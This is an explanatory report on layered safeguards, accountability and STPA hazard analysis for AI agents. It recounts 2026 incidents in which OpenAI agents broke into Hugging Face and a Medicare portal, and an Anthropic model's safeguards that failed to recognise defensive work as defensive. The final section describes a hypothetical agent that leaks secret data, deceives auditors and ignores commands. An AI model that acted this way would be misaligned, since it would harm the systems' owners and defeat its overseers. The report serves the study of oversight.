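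These studies suggest that safeguards built from similar AI models probably do not fail independently. They are weaker evidence about the four layers as a whole, because a spending cap or an insurance requirement does not interpret text and so cannot misread it. But layers of different kinds can still fail from a common cause. In a theoretical comparison of seven AI safety techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes. One is that developers may be unwilling to pay for safety. A company under pressure to cut costs could weaken its testing, monitoring and human review at the same time.

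### The case against more layers

The arithmetic so far assumes that a new layer leaves the existing ones unchanged. Critics of redundancy think this is often wrong.

Each added safeguard brings new parts that can interact with the existing ones, which is one side of Perrow's dilemma. The AWS outage of October 2025 began when one backup copy of the DNS Enactor overtook another and the two conflicted. Running a single copy would have prevented this conflict but left no backup if that copy stopped working.

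A safeguard can also cause an accident while working as designed. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller's late instruction would have worked if TCAS had not reacted. A second safeguard can defeat the first if they act in opposite directions. TCAS is still useful because it works even when a controller misses a conflict.

People may become less careful when they know that someone else is also checking. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of improper orders. The company adds a second, both relax, and each now misses 30%. Even if their errors are independent, together they miss 9%, so paying a second reviewer has reduced misses by only one percentage point. If each misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful reviewer.

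Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that adding guards at a nuclear site may not make it safer. Guards may leave the work to one another, and each new guard is another person who might help an attacker. Managers may also take more risks because they feel better protected. Similarly, a company that installs good monitoring may raise its agents' spending limits until it is no safer than before.

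Finally, layers that can each block an action also block legitimate ones. If four independent layers each wrongly reject 5% of proper orders, together they reject about 19%. Requiring fewer approvals reduces these false alarms but lets more improper orders through. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the number of approvals based on the loss from each kind of mistake reduced the expected loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for correlation increased the reduction to about 16%.

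These are good reasons not to add layers by default, but weaker reasons to reject a well-chosen second layer, because a single safeguard that misses one improper order in ten is often unacceptable too. Wahlström and Rollenhagen recommend diversity and separation, which reduce the chance of a common-cause failure but never eliminate it.

### What diversity costs

Diversity means using safeguards that work in different ways. If a purchasing agent accepts a forged invoice, a second language model that reads the same invoice may accept it too. A spending cap in the payment service does not depend on the invoice, so it still blocks any order above the limit, although smaller orders will go through.

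A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10% of improper orders. The company could add one that misses only 5%, but if the first also misses three-fifths of those, 3% of improper orders get past both. Or it could add one that misses 20% independently of the first, and only 2% would get past both. However, the second option may do worse if the first safeguard is out of service.

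Using safeguards from different suppliers does not guarantee that they will fail on different cases. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more shared errors among models from the same company, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models. A company should therefore measure how often its own safeguards fail together, which requires test cases with known answers. Measuring can be worthwhile because the pairs of models in Nogueira and colleagues' study differed considerably.

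Adding a weaker model can also make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which. It may be better to ask a person when models disagree. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on one test of general knowledge, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did, but the stronger model was better on another test.

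Human reviewers differ more from AI models than the models differ from each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that humans and AI models learn from different data in different ways, so their errors should overlap less. One piece of evidence is that altered images which reliably fool image-recognition models affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look. It is plausible that errors in checking invoices would also overlap less, but people are slow and expensive, and they may approve whatever the software recommends.

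Diverse safeguards can still share a flawed instruction. If the company tells a human reviewer, a language model and the payment service to enforce a limit of €4,000 per sub-agent, all of them can follow that instruction and still let three sub-agents spend €12,000 against a €10,000 budget. Someone has to write the requirements for at least one safeguard separately, starting from the harm it should prevent, and then explain any differences between the two versions.

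### What separation costs

Separation means keeping safeguards from depending on the same equipment, data, staff or supplier. A robotaxi company could give the first responders' hotline its own staff so that a surge of requests from cars cannot delay hotline calls, though those staff would have little to do on most days.

Safeguards can also be separated in time. Wahlström and Rollenhagen describe a nuclear industry rule, sometimes called the 30-minute rule, that requires a plant to be able to manage for a certain time without manual action. Operators then do not have to rush to diagnose a problem as soon as it begins, but designers must build automatic systems that can handle it alone for that long.

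Isolating AI agents from the outside world is the most thorough form of separation, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that it would also remove much of the agents' economic value, which comes from acting on that world. They therefore prefer an enclosure with a few monitored openings, though each opening could let harm through. Safety checks also add computing costs and delay, so careful companies may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for certified agents or all companies have to meet the same standard.

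Too much separation between safeguards makes them harder to coordinate. TCAS could work without the Zurich control centre, but controllers there could not see its instructions. The automatic link that the BFU recommended would send them those instructions. If the link carries information only from the aircraft to the ground, a fault in the control centre cannot spread through it to the aircraft. Even then, a controller busy with another aircraft may not look at the screen in time.

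## Investigating failures, assigning responsibility and changing the rules

Safeguards that are reliable and separate when a company installs them can weaken over the years, even if nobody decides to weaken them. An overseer therefore has to learn from failures, preferably small ones, and change the rules before a large one happens. This depends on people reporting what went wrong, including their own mistakes, even though they know somebody may later use the report to decide who pays or goes to prison.

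### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space whose three edges are bankruptcy, an unmanageable workload and an accident. Managers steer away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff steer away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Together these pressures push the work towards the accident edge. Costs appear in the accounts every month and staff notice a heavy workload immediately, but people usually can't see the accident edge until they have crossed it.

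Suppose an employee checks every large payment a company's AI agent tries to make, and this prevents one serious loss every five years on average. If the company abolishes the check, it immediately saves the employee's salary. It has an 82% chance of avoiding a serious loss in the first year (e⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.82) and a 55% chance of avoiding one for three years. If three years pass without a loss, the managers will probably think they were right and may look for another check to abolish.

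When a system has several layers of safeguards and one lapses, the others usually still prevent the accident, so the lapse has no visible effect. Rasmussen thought that defences under constant cost pressure tend to degrade because the people at each layer cannot see how much depends on them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a similar pattern in the history of the *Challenger*'s O-rings. The seals came back damaged from several earlier flights, but engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. Each safe return made the next such judgement easier. The engineers were mostly following NASA's rules, so Vaughan does not attribute the disaster to misconduct by a few managers.

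Drift is much easier to recognise after an accident than before. Rasmussen relied on accident reports, and investigators write few reports on companies that cut costs without having an accident. Some of those companies may have removed checks that were unnecessary. His account gives a good reason to expect safeguards to weaken, but managers can't use it to judge how close their company is to the limit of safe operation.

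Rasmussen did not expect safety campaigns to solve the problem, because the pressures continue after the campaign ends. He recommended making the edge of safe operation visible and helping people learn to recover when they get near it. A company with human reviewers could, for example, record how long they spend on each request and how many planted errors they catch. If both figures fall, managers can see that review is weakening before the reviewers miss something important.

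### Hollnagel's four abilities

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher who helped found resilience engineering, lists four abilities an organisation needs in order to keep working when conditions change. It must respond to what is happening now, monitor what could soon become a problem, anticipate developments further ahead, and learn from experience.

Waymo's handling of the blackout shows the difference between responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. The company responded by suspending its service. Its monitoring was weaker because it had no alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, and it learned from this by adding one. A company that learns only from its own past will be ready for the next blackout, but perhaps not for an earthquake, when roads and phone networks may fail as well as traffic lights. Anticipating would mean asking in advance how an earthquake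 would affect the fleet.

Hollnagel also wants organisations to study ordinary work that goes well. This is a sensible response to drift, since most drift happens on days without an accident. When researchers asked the restaurant staff how they worked, they learned that the staff mopped with hot water, which an accident report might never have mentioned.

The evidence for the four abilities as a package is thin. Hollnagel's main tool for assessing them is a questionnaire that an organisation's own staff usually answer. It can start a useful discussion, but a good score does not show that the organisation will have fewer accidents. Leveson also objects that safety engineers never limited themselves to studying failures, as Hollnagel suggests they did.

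### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models OpenAI meant to keep isolated were already reaching the open internet by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI later conceded that it could have responded faster to early signals.

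Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, but did not learn whose agent it was until the following week, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). OpenAI publicly attributed the incident to its own models on 21 July, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with one of Anthropic's models, but the model's safeguards failed to identify their work as defensive. They switched to a Chinese model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm what its models had done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training. In August, OpenAI published a fuller account,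 which included plans to monitor models in development more closely.

Another incident had already happened by then, but nobody had reported it. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Drawing on almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released on 23 November, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next.

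OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They then spent several days confirming the problem. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

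The news took about 92 days to reach the people who could direct a national response. For roughly the first 54 days, OpenAI had not documented the incident. For the next 29, it knew but had not told the government. The news then took another nine days to reach those people within the government. Checking the inbox every hour would have saved about a day and a half, whereas better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved weeks.

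OpenAI says it now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said this allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). This is the company's own account of its improvement, but the change addresses the longest delay.

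### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Nobody disputes that an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, but it is harder to say who should answer for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could know what it would do and control it. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after its makers finish it, so neither they nor its users can predict it well enough. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that they will sometimes cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

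One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict exactly what will happen. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground doesn't know whom it will bite, but is still at fault. This fits OpenAI fairly well. After the Hugging Face incident, the social scientist Hannes Cools told reporters that switching off safeguards is a human decision, according to WTOP News. OpenAI may not have foreseen that agents would visit the Medicare portal, but it could foresee that agents without the usual safeguards might go somewhere they shouldn't.

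Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the harm to those affected, no official who can answer to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next case. Closing one can leave the others open. For example, an insurer can compensate a victim without anybody explaining what happened.

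Responsibility can also disappear when too many people share it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, writing about government officials. Reed and colleagues find the same problem in AI supply chains, where each company knows only some of the risks. Suppliers often keep what they know confidential, and some risks arise only when their products interact. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that agents that start sub-agents make these chains longer and less stable.

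Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated company that uses the AI mainly responsible, and give its suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. This seems better than making one party responsible for everything, but it requires a regulator to find out who knew what, and suppliers have reasons to withhold that information.

In practice, people often blame whoever was nearest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), using accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of these accidents focused on operators who had limited control over the automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, and Elish thinks operators similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

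The Tempe crash followed this pattern. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was later charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been watching a video, so she deserved some of the blame, but Uber had restricted the brakes and cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

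Elish's cases show that this happens but not how often. Experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) give some further support. When a human driver and an automated system shared control of a car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the driver more than the system.

No operator was directing OpenAI's agents, and much of the discussion was about "rogue" AI instead. Cools thinks this language draws some criticism away from the company. *No One to Blame* lists shifting blame onto the AI system as a form of deflection, alongside shifting it onto end users. Research on simpler systems may be a poor guide to what works for agents. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) points out that a person can review each answer from a chatbot, while an agent takes many steps between reviews. It found no study of agents in the literature it examined.

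### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that beyond a certain level of autonomy nobody can divide up responsibility properly. They set four requirements for a proper division:

- A party is responsible only if it helped cause the outcome.
- A party's share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
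- At least one party has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

Machines count as parties here, although a court can't fine one.

The theorem is about loops in which people and AI agents react to one another, such as two trading agents and a compliance officer who adjusts their limits after seeing their trades. Each agent's autonomy score is the share of its actions that its human supervisor would not have approved, multiplied by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest autonomy score in the loop.

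If the loop has *n* parties, their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). The shares have to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is the "accountability horizon", which is about 0.667 for three parties.

In one of the paper's examples, a trading firm has a loop of three and a Λ of 0.621. The shares of responsibility can add up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, just enough to cover the required total of 1. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can reach only 0.9, so 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits do not help unless they make the agents less autonomous. The theorem does not apply where people review the agents' work but the agents do not react to the reviewers, because then there is no loop.

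Real institutions do not meet these conditions very well, and the limit on foresight is the biggest problem. Suppose a driver runs a red light, which carries a 2% chance of killing somebody, and a pedestrian dies. Under the second requirement, the driver is at most 2% responsible, and if nobody else was involved, nobody is responsible for the other 98%. No court caps a person's share of responsibility at the probability of the accident. Courts usually use foreseeability to help decide whether someone is liable at all and for what kinds of harm.

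The example contains no AI, so it also undermines the claim that a proper division always exists below the horizon. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof of that claim assumes that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is false for most rare accidents. They also ran the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency.

The model also leaves out the people who set up the loop. It covers outcomes that only the parties inside the loop can affect, so a manager who decided to use the trading agents is assigned no share of the responsibility. In most real cases, that manager or the company is the obvious party to hold responsible.

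Finally, the theorem assumes that the loop settles into one stable state. The two lamp sellers' pricing agents never settle, because they raise the price in every round. Markets in a crash may not settle either, so the theorem does not cover some of the most dangerous loops.

The lamp example supports a weaker version of the argument. The price kept rising only because both agents reacted, so any division of the increase between them is somewhat arbitrary. An institution that uses highly autonomous agents in loops like this may have to leave some responsibility unassigned or hold somebody responsible for an outcome they could not foresee, as product liability law already does.

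### Who pays under the EU's revised product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes companies liable for harm from defective products even without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

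| Who may be liable | When |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a software developer | The product is defective |
| Maker of a component | The component made the product defective, and the manufacturer had agreed to its inclusion |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the product | The original manufacturer did not control the modification |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
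| Warehouse and delivery service | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | Nobody above can be found in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

If several of these parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the parties can divide it among themselves afterwards. This avoids much of the problem of many hands, at least for the victim. A company that only uses an AI agent is not in the table, although it may still be liable for carelessness under national law.

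The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would often be hopeless with a complicated AI system, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by their own later updates, which matters for software that changes every week.

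Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or loss of data that they did not use professionally. It would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia even if the agents had entered European systems. Nor would it compensate a company whose sub-agents spent €12,000 on a €10,000 budget, or passengers on a bus stuck behind a stationary robotaxi.

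### Why companies may prefer not to know

A company that monitors its agents well creates records that a court or regulator can use against it. For example, the team at OpenAI that noticed warning signs in May was doing its job, but its observation is now also evidence that the company could have acted earlier.

Suppose one of a company's agents has entered somebody else's system, and the company could discover this by searching its logs. If it searches and reports the incident, it pays a penalty *R*. If it does not search, outsiders discover the incident with probability *d*, in which case the company pays *P*. Ignoring other costs, searching is cheaper only if *R* < *d* × *P*. With a 10% chance of discovery and a penalty of €10 million in both cases, searching costs €10 million and not searching costs €1 million on average. If the regulator cuts the penalty for prompt reports to €500,000,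 searching becomes cheaper.

Real companies have other motives, such as fixing faults and keeping their customers' trust. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae. But if OpenAI had not searched, it might never have had to apologise to that parliament. Requiring companies to report incidents within a fixed time of discovering them does not remove the incentive to avoid searching, because the deadline applies only once a company knows about an incident. Companies also need to be required to search.

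The EU directive partly addresses this. Unless national law rules the defence out, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that it didn't know about the defect is not enough. But a company can disclose only evidence it has, so a disclosure order may help a victim less if the company never kept the records.

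Employees face a similar choice when they consider reporting their own mistakes. Some of the best evidence comes from air traffic control. In 2001, Denmark introduced confidential reporting and protected controllers from punishment for most mistakes. Their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service. In the Netherlands, prosecutors brought criminal charges against controllers over a near miss in 1998. Reports then fell by about half, as Sidney Dekker notes in his work on the criminalisation of error.

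These are two before-and-after comparisons without control groups, and some of the new Danish reports were probably about minor events. But an increase from 15 to over 900 is hard to explain unless controllers had previously left many events unreported.

### Aviation's separate investigations

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

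The American aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so from 1976 NASA ran the programme. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

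Serious accidents go to safety investigators, whose job differs from that of the police. Under ICAO's Annex 13, a safety investigation exists only to prevent future accidents and must not assign blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can run separate proceedings. Investigators normally keep witness statements and cockpit recordings confidential, although an authority can release them if it decides that disclosure matters more. American law also prevents lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a claim for damages.

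People can still face consequences when investigation is kept separate from blame. The BFU's report on Überlingen set out the failures of the Zurich centre in detail without finding anyone guilty. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the air traffic controller in 2004, a few months before the BFU published its findings about the controller's working conditions.

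Commercial flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but engines, simulators and warning systems have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the change comes from separate investigations. The case for them rests mainly on the evidence about reporting and on the quality of the investigations. The BFU traced a collision to a disconnected telephone line and a contradiction between manuals, causes that a court looking for a guilty person might have had less reason to pursue.

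The arrangement may also be hard to copy for AI. Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft and lose passengers when any airline has a crash, so they benefit from one another's lessons. An AI company may regard the details of its training and tests as commercial secrets. It also holds most of the evidence on its own computers, while aviation investigators can recover the wreckage and flight recorders. A public investigator of AI incidents would need legal power to enter the company and read its records, with strict limits on passing them to prosecutors or competitors.

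### Australia's response

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of the Medicare incident in September 2026. The Prime Minister's department ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but the government did not publish the findings.

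This differs from aviation practice in two ways. The agency whose inbox had delayed the response took part in the review, and other organisations received recommendations without the facts behind them. Security may justify keeping the technical details secret, but the account of who told whom became public only because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents.

The political scientist Mark Bovens holds that accountability requires information about what someone did, a body that can make them justify it, and the power to impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies this test to six existing ways of overseeing AI and finds all three conditions working in American regulation of medical devices.

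In the Medicare case, the government received the information 83 days after the incident. When a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October, he apologised and agreed that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Federal police, however, opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

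The Australian government intends to create an AI safety regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. It is considering six duties for AI companies, including managing serious risks, reporting incidents promptly and allowing independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Evaluations would give the regulator a source of information besides the companies' own reports.

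EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, and that it creates no duty and sets no start date. Some of the coverage made these plans sound more definite than they are. Companies still decide whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

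Officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a company that developed a harmful model without taking reasonable precautions. The offence would address the argument that nobody at the company intended what the agent did by focusing on the decisions people made beforehand. Its effect on reporting is less certain. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics, but the government has not settled the details. If the protection does not cover the criminal offence, employees who discover an incident will have a good reason to consult a lawyer before reporting it to the regulator.

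## Analysing the oversight arrangement as a whole

Hazard analysis tries to find the causes of harm before it happens, ideally while the system is still being designed. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, so they would have missed much of what went wrong at Überlingen and in the AWS outage, where most of the machines did what their designers intended. STAMP and STPA look for flaws in control instead.

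### The STAMP accident model

According to the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident happens because the control structure did not enforce a safety constraint. This can happen because a part broke, nobody thought of the constraint, a controller gave the wrong order or none at all, or the controller relied on late or wrong information.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The cars, the ferries and the device had all worked. The device's process model classed any movement without the engine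 as theft, apparently because nobody had considered that the cars might travel by ferry.

An analyst looking for broken parts would probably use a fault tree, a method Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. In an early example, a hot water tank bursts if its relief valve fails to open while the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve fails to stop the heating. If each of the four parts fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the tank is in danger 0.01 × (1 − 0.99³), or about 0.03%, of the time. The tree also shows that the relief valve matters most, because every combination of failures that bursts the tank includes it.

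This works well for tanks, but a fault tree contains only what its author thought of. Thomas reproduces one for an aircraft collision avoidance system. It covers an alert that does not appear and one that the air traffic controller dismisses as false, but not one that the controller doesn't notice. The tree shows computer failure as a single box with no further detail. It is hard to give that box a meaningful probability because software doesn't wear out like a valve, and a program with a flawed specification will make the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise.

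Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a model's test scores as evidence that a whole system is safe. One of their examples is a model that helped American healthcare providers decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers had been concerned about bias, but the model used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spent far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

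### Step 1: losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the STAMP model into a four-step procedure. A hypothetical machine manufacturer can illustrate the steps. It uses an AI agent to buy parts on an online marketplace, where suppliers' agents make the offers. A finance team supervises the purchasing agent, a platform runs the marketplace, and a regulator oversees the platform. They share some rules, but nobody governs all the agents.

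The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned consider unacceptable, whatever the cause. The company does not want to pay for parts it does not need (L1) or stop production because a part is missing (L2). The regulator does not want buyers to pay too much because suppliers have stopped competing (L3). Without L2, the safest purchasing agent would be one that never buys anything.

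The next task is to find the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- **H1:** The company is bound by orders it would not have approved. This can lead to L1.
- **H2:** The company has no order in place for a part it will soon need. This can lead to L2.
- **H3:** The suppliers' agents keep prices high by matching one another. This can lead to L3.

Reversing a hazard gives a first safety constraint. H1, for example, becomes the constraint that the company must not be bound by orders it would not have approved. This is still too vague to implement or check, so the remaining steps make it more specific.

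### Step 2: the control structure

The analyst then draws the control structure, usually as boxes joined by arrows, though the same content fits in a table.

| Controller | Actions it can take | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Set rules for the platform, demand data, order changes | A yearly report from the platform, buyers' complaints |
| Platform | Admit or suspend agents, set the time allowed for cancelling orders | Every offer and order as it happens |
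| Finance team | Set the budget, approve large orders, suspend the purchasing agent | A list of orders each morning, suppliers' invoices |
| Purchasing agent | Place or cancel orders | Offers, confirmations, the company's stock levels |
| Suppliers' agents | Make, change or withdraw offers | Orders, competitors' prices |

The table shows a weakness in how information is shared. The platform receives each order immediately but does not have the company's budget, while the finance team, which knows the budget, may not hear of an order until the next morning. No information passes directly from the platform to the finance team. Similarly, the platform has the price data that would reveal H3, but the regulator sees only an annual summary.

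### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four types:

- The controller does not take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes the action, and this causes a hazard.
- The controller takes the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

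The analyst checks every action in the control structure against all four. Here are the results for three of them.

| Action | Not taken | Taken, causing a hazard | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance team suspends the purchasing agent | The agent keeps ordering after a supplier's agent has tricked it (H1) | The team stops a sound agent while a vital part is running out (H2) | The team stops the agent after its orders have become binding (H1) | The team restarts the agent before fixing the fault (H1) or forgets to restart it (H2) |
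| Finance team approves a large order | An order for a vital part waits unread (H2) | The team approves parts that the company already has (H1) | The team approves the order after the offer has expired (H2) | Does not apply |
| Platform suspends a supplier's agent | Suppliers' agents go on matching one another's prices (H3) | The platform suspends the only supplier of a part (H2) | The platform acts after buyers have signed long contracts at high prices (H3) | The agent returns with the same pricing program (H3) |

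The second type is easy to forget if we think of oversight mainly as a way to restrain the agent. A finance team that suspends the agent at the slightest doubt will reduce H1 but increase H2. At this stage the analyst does not ask how likely each entry is or whether a safeguard already exists.

### Step 4: loss scenarios and safety constraints

Finally, the analyst asks how each unsafe control action could come about. Suppose the finance team suspends the purchasing agent after its orders have become binding. There are several possible explanations:

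- The platform makes orders binding after 30 minutes, but the team does not see them until the next morning.
- The list describes an order as "pending". The team takes this to mean that it can still cancel, while the platform uses the word for any order awaiting delivery.
- An employee notices the problem in time but needs a manager's permission, and the manager does not want to hold up production at the end of the quarter.

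The analyst also has to consider cases in which the controller acts correctly but without effect. The finance team might suspend the agent promptly, but suppliers might then accept offers it had already sent. Or the platform might automatically restart agents that have been inactive for an hour. Nothing has to break in any of these scenarios, and in the last two the finance team has made no mistake.

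These causes lead to more specific safety constraints. Each one depends on a particular governance capability.

| Safety constraint | Capability required |
|---|---|
| The payment service must refuse any order that would take total commitments above the budget | Setting limits |
| The platform must notify the finance team of every order within one minute | Observing |
| The platform must give the regulator all suppliers' prices every week | Observing |
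| Each notice must state how long the company has to cancel | Understanding |
| Any member of the finance team must be able to suspend the agent within 15 minutes of a notice, and this must withdraw its open offers within one minute | Intervening |
| The platform must not restart an agent that its owner has suspended | Coordinating |
| The finance team must repeat the analysis after every suspension and whenever the platform changes its rules | Learning |

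The time limits are invented, but they have to fit together. One minute for the notice, 15 for the decision and one for carrying it out add up to 17 minutes, within the 30 minutes allowed for cancelling. If the platform shortens that period to 15 minutes, the finance team can follow every rule and still be too late to cancel an order, even though the company has changed nothing. The budget limit would still prevent the worst losses, but it would let through any unwanted order that the company can afford.

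### Applications to AI

The most detailed application to advanced AI is *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). It examines a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, giving it access to secret code. Other AI models and human auditors check the agent's work. Mylius started from 18 hazards and pursued one of them, the agent sending sensitive data out of the company. He then traced four of the resulting unsafe control actions back to their causes.

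Some causes are technical, such as a faulty reset of the agent's memory that nobody checks. Others are human or organisational. The agent might persuade an auditor that suspicious work is harmless. Or the security team might notice an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down, because a research deadline is near and the team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. Testing the AI model alone would not reveal that last cause.

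Tomek Korbak and colleagues had sketched a safety argument for the same scenario, and the STPA analysis made explicit several causes that a fuller version should address. But their sketch was not meant to be complete, so this was not a fair comparison of the methods. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He worked alone and studied a hypothetical company, so his analysis shows that STPA can produce plausible scenarios for such a company, but not whether a real one would learn anything new or become safer.

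*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) aims to make this kind of analysis easier to repeat. It takes a simple loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and lists ways each part of the loop could fail. For example, people may refuse to switch off a system because their business depends on it, or relax a rule after a few years without accidents when they had only been lucky. They may also overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do. The AI may ignore a command that conflicts with its own goals. Analysts can use the list as prompts in the fourth step of STPA.

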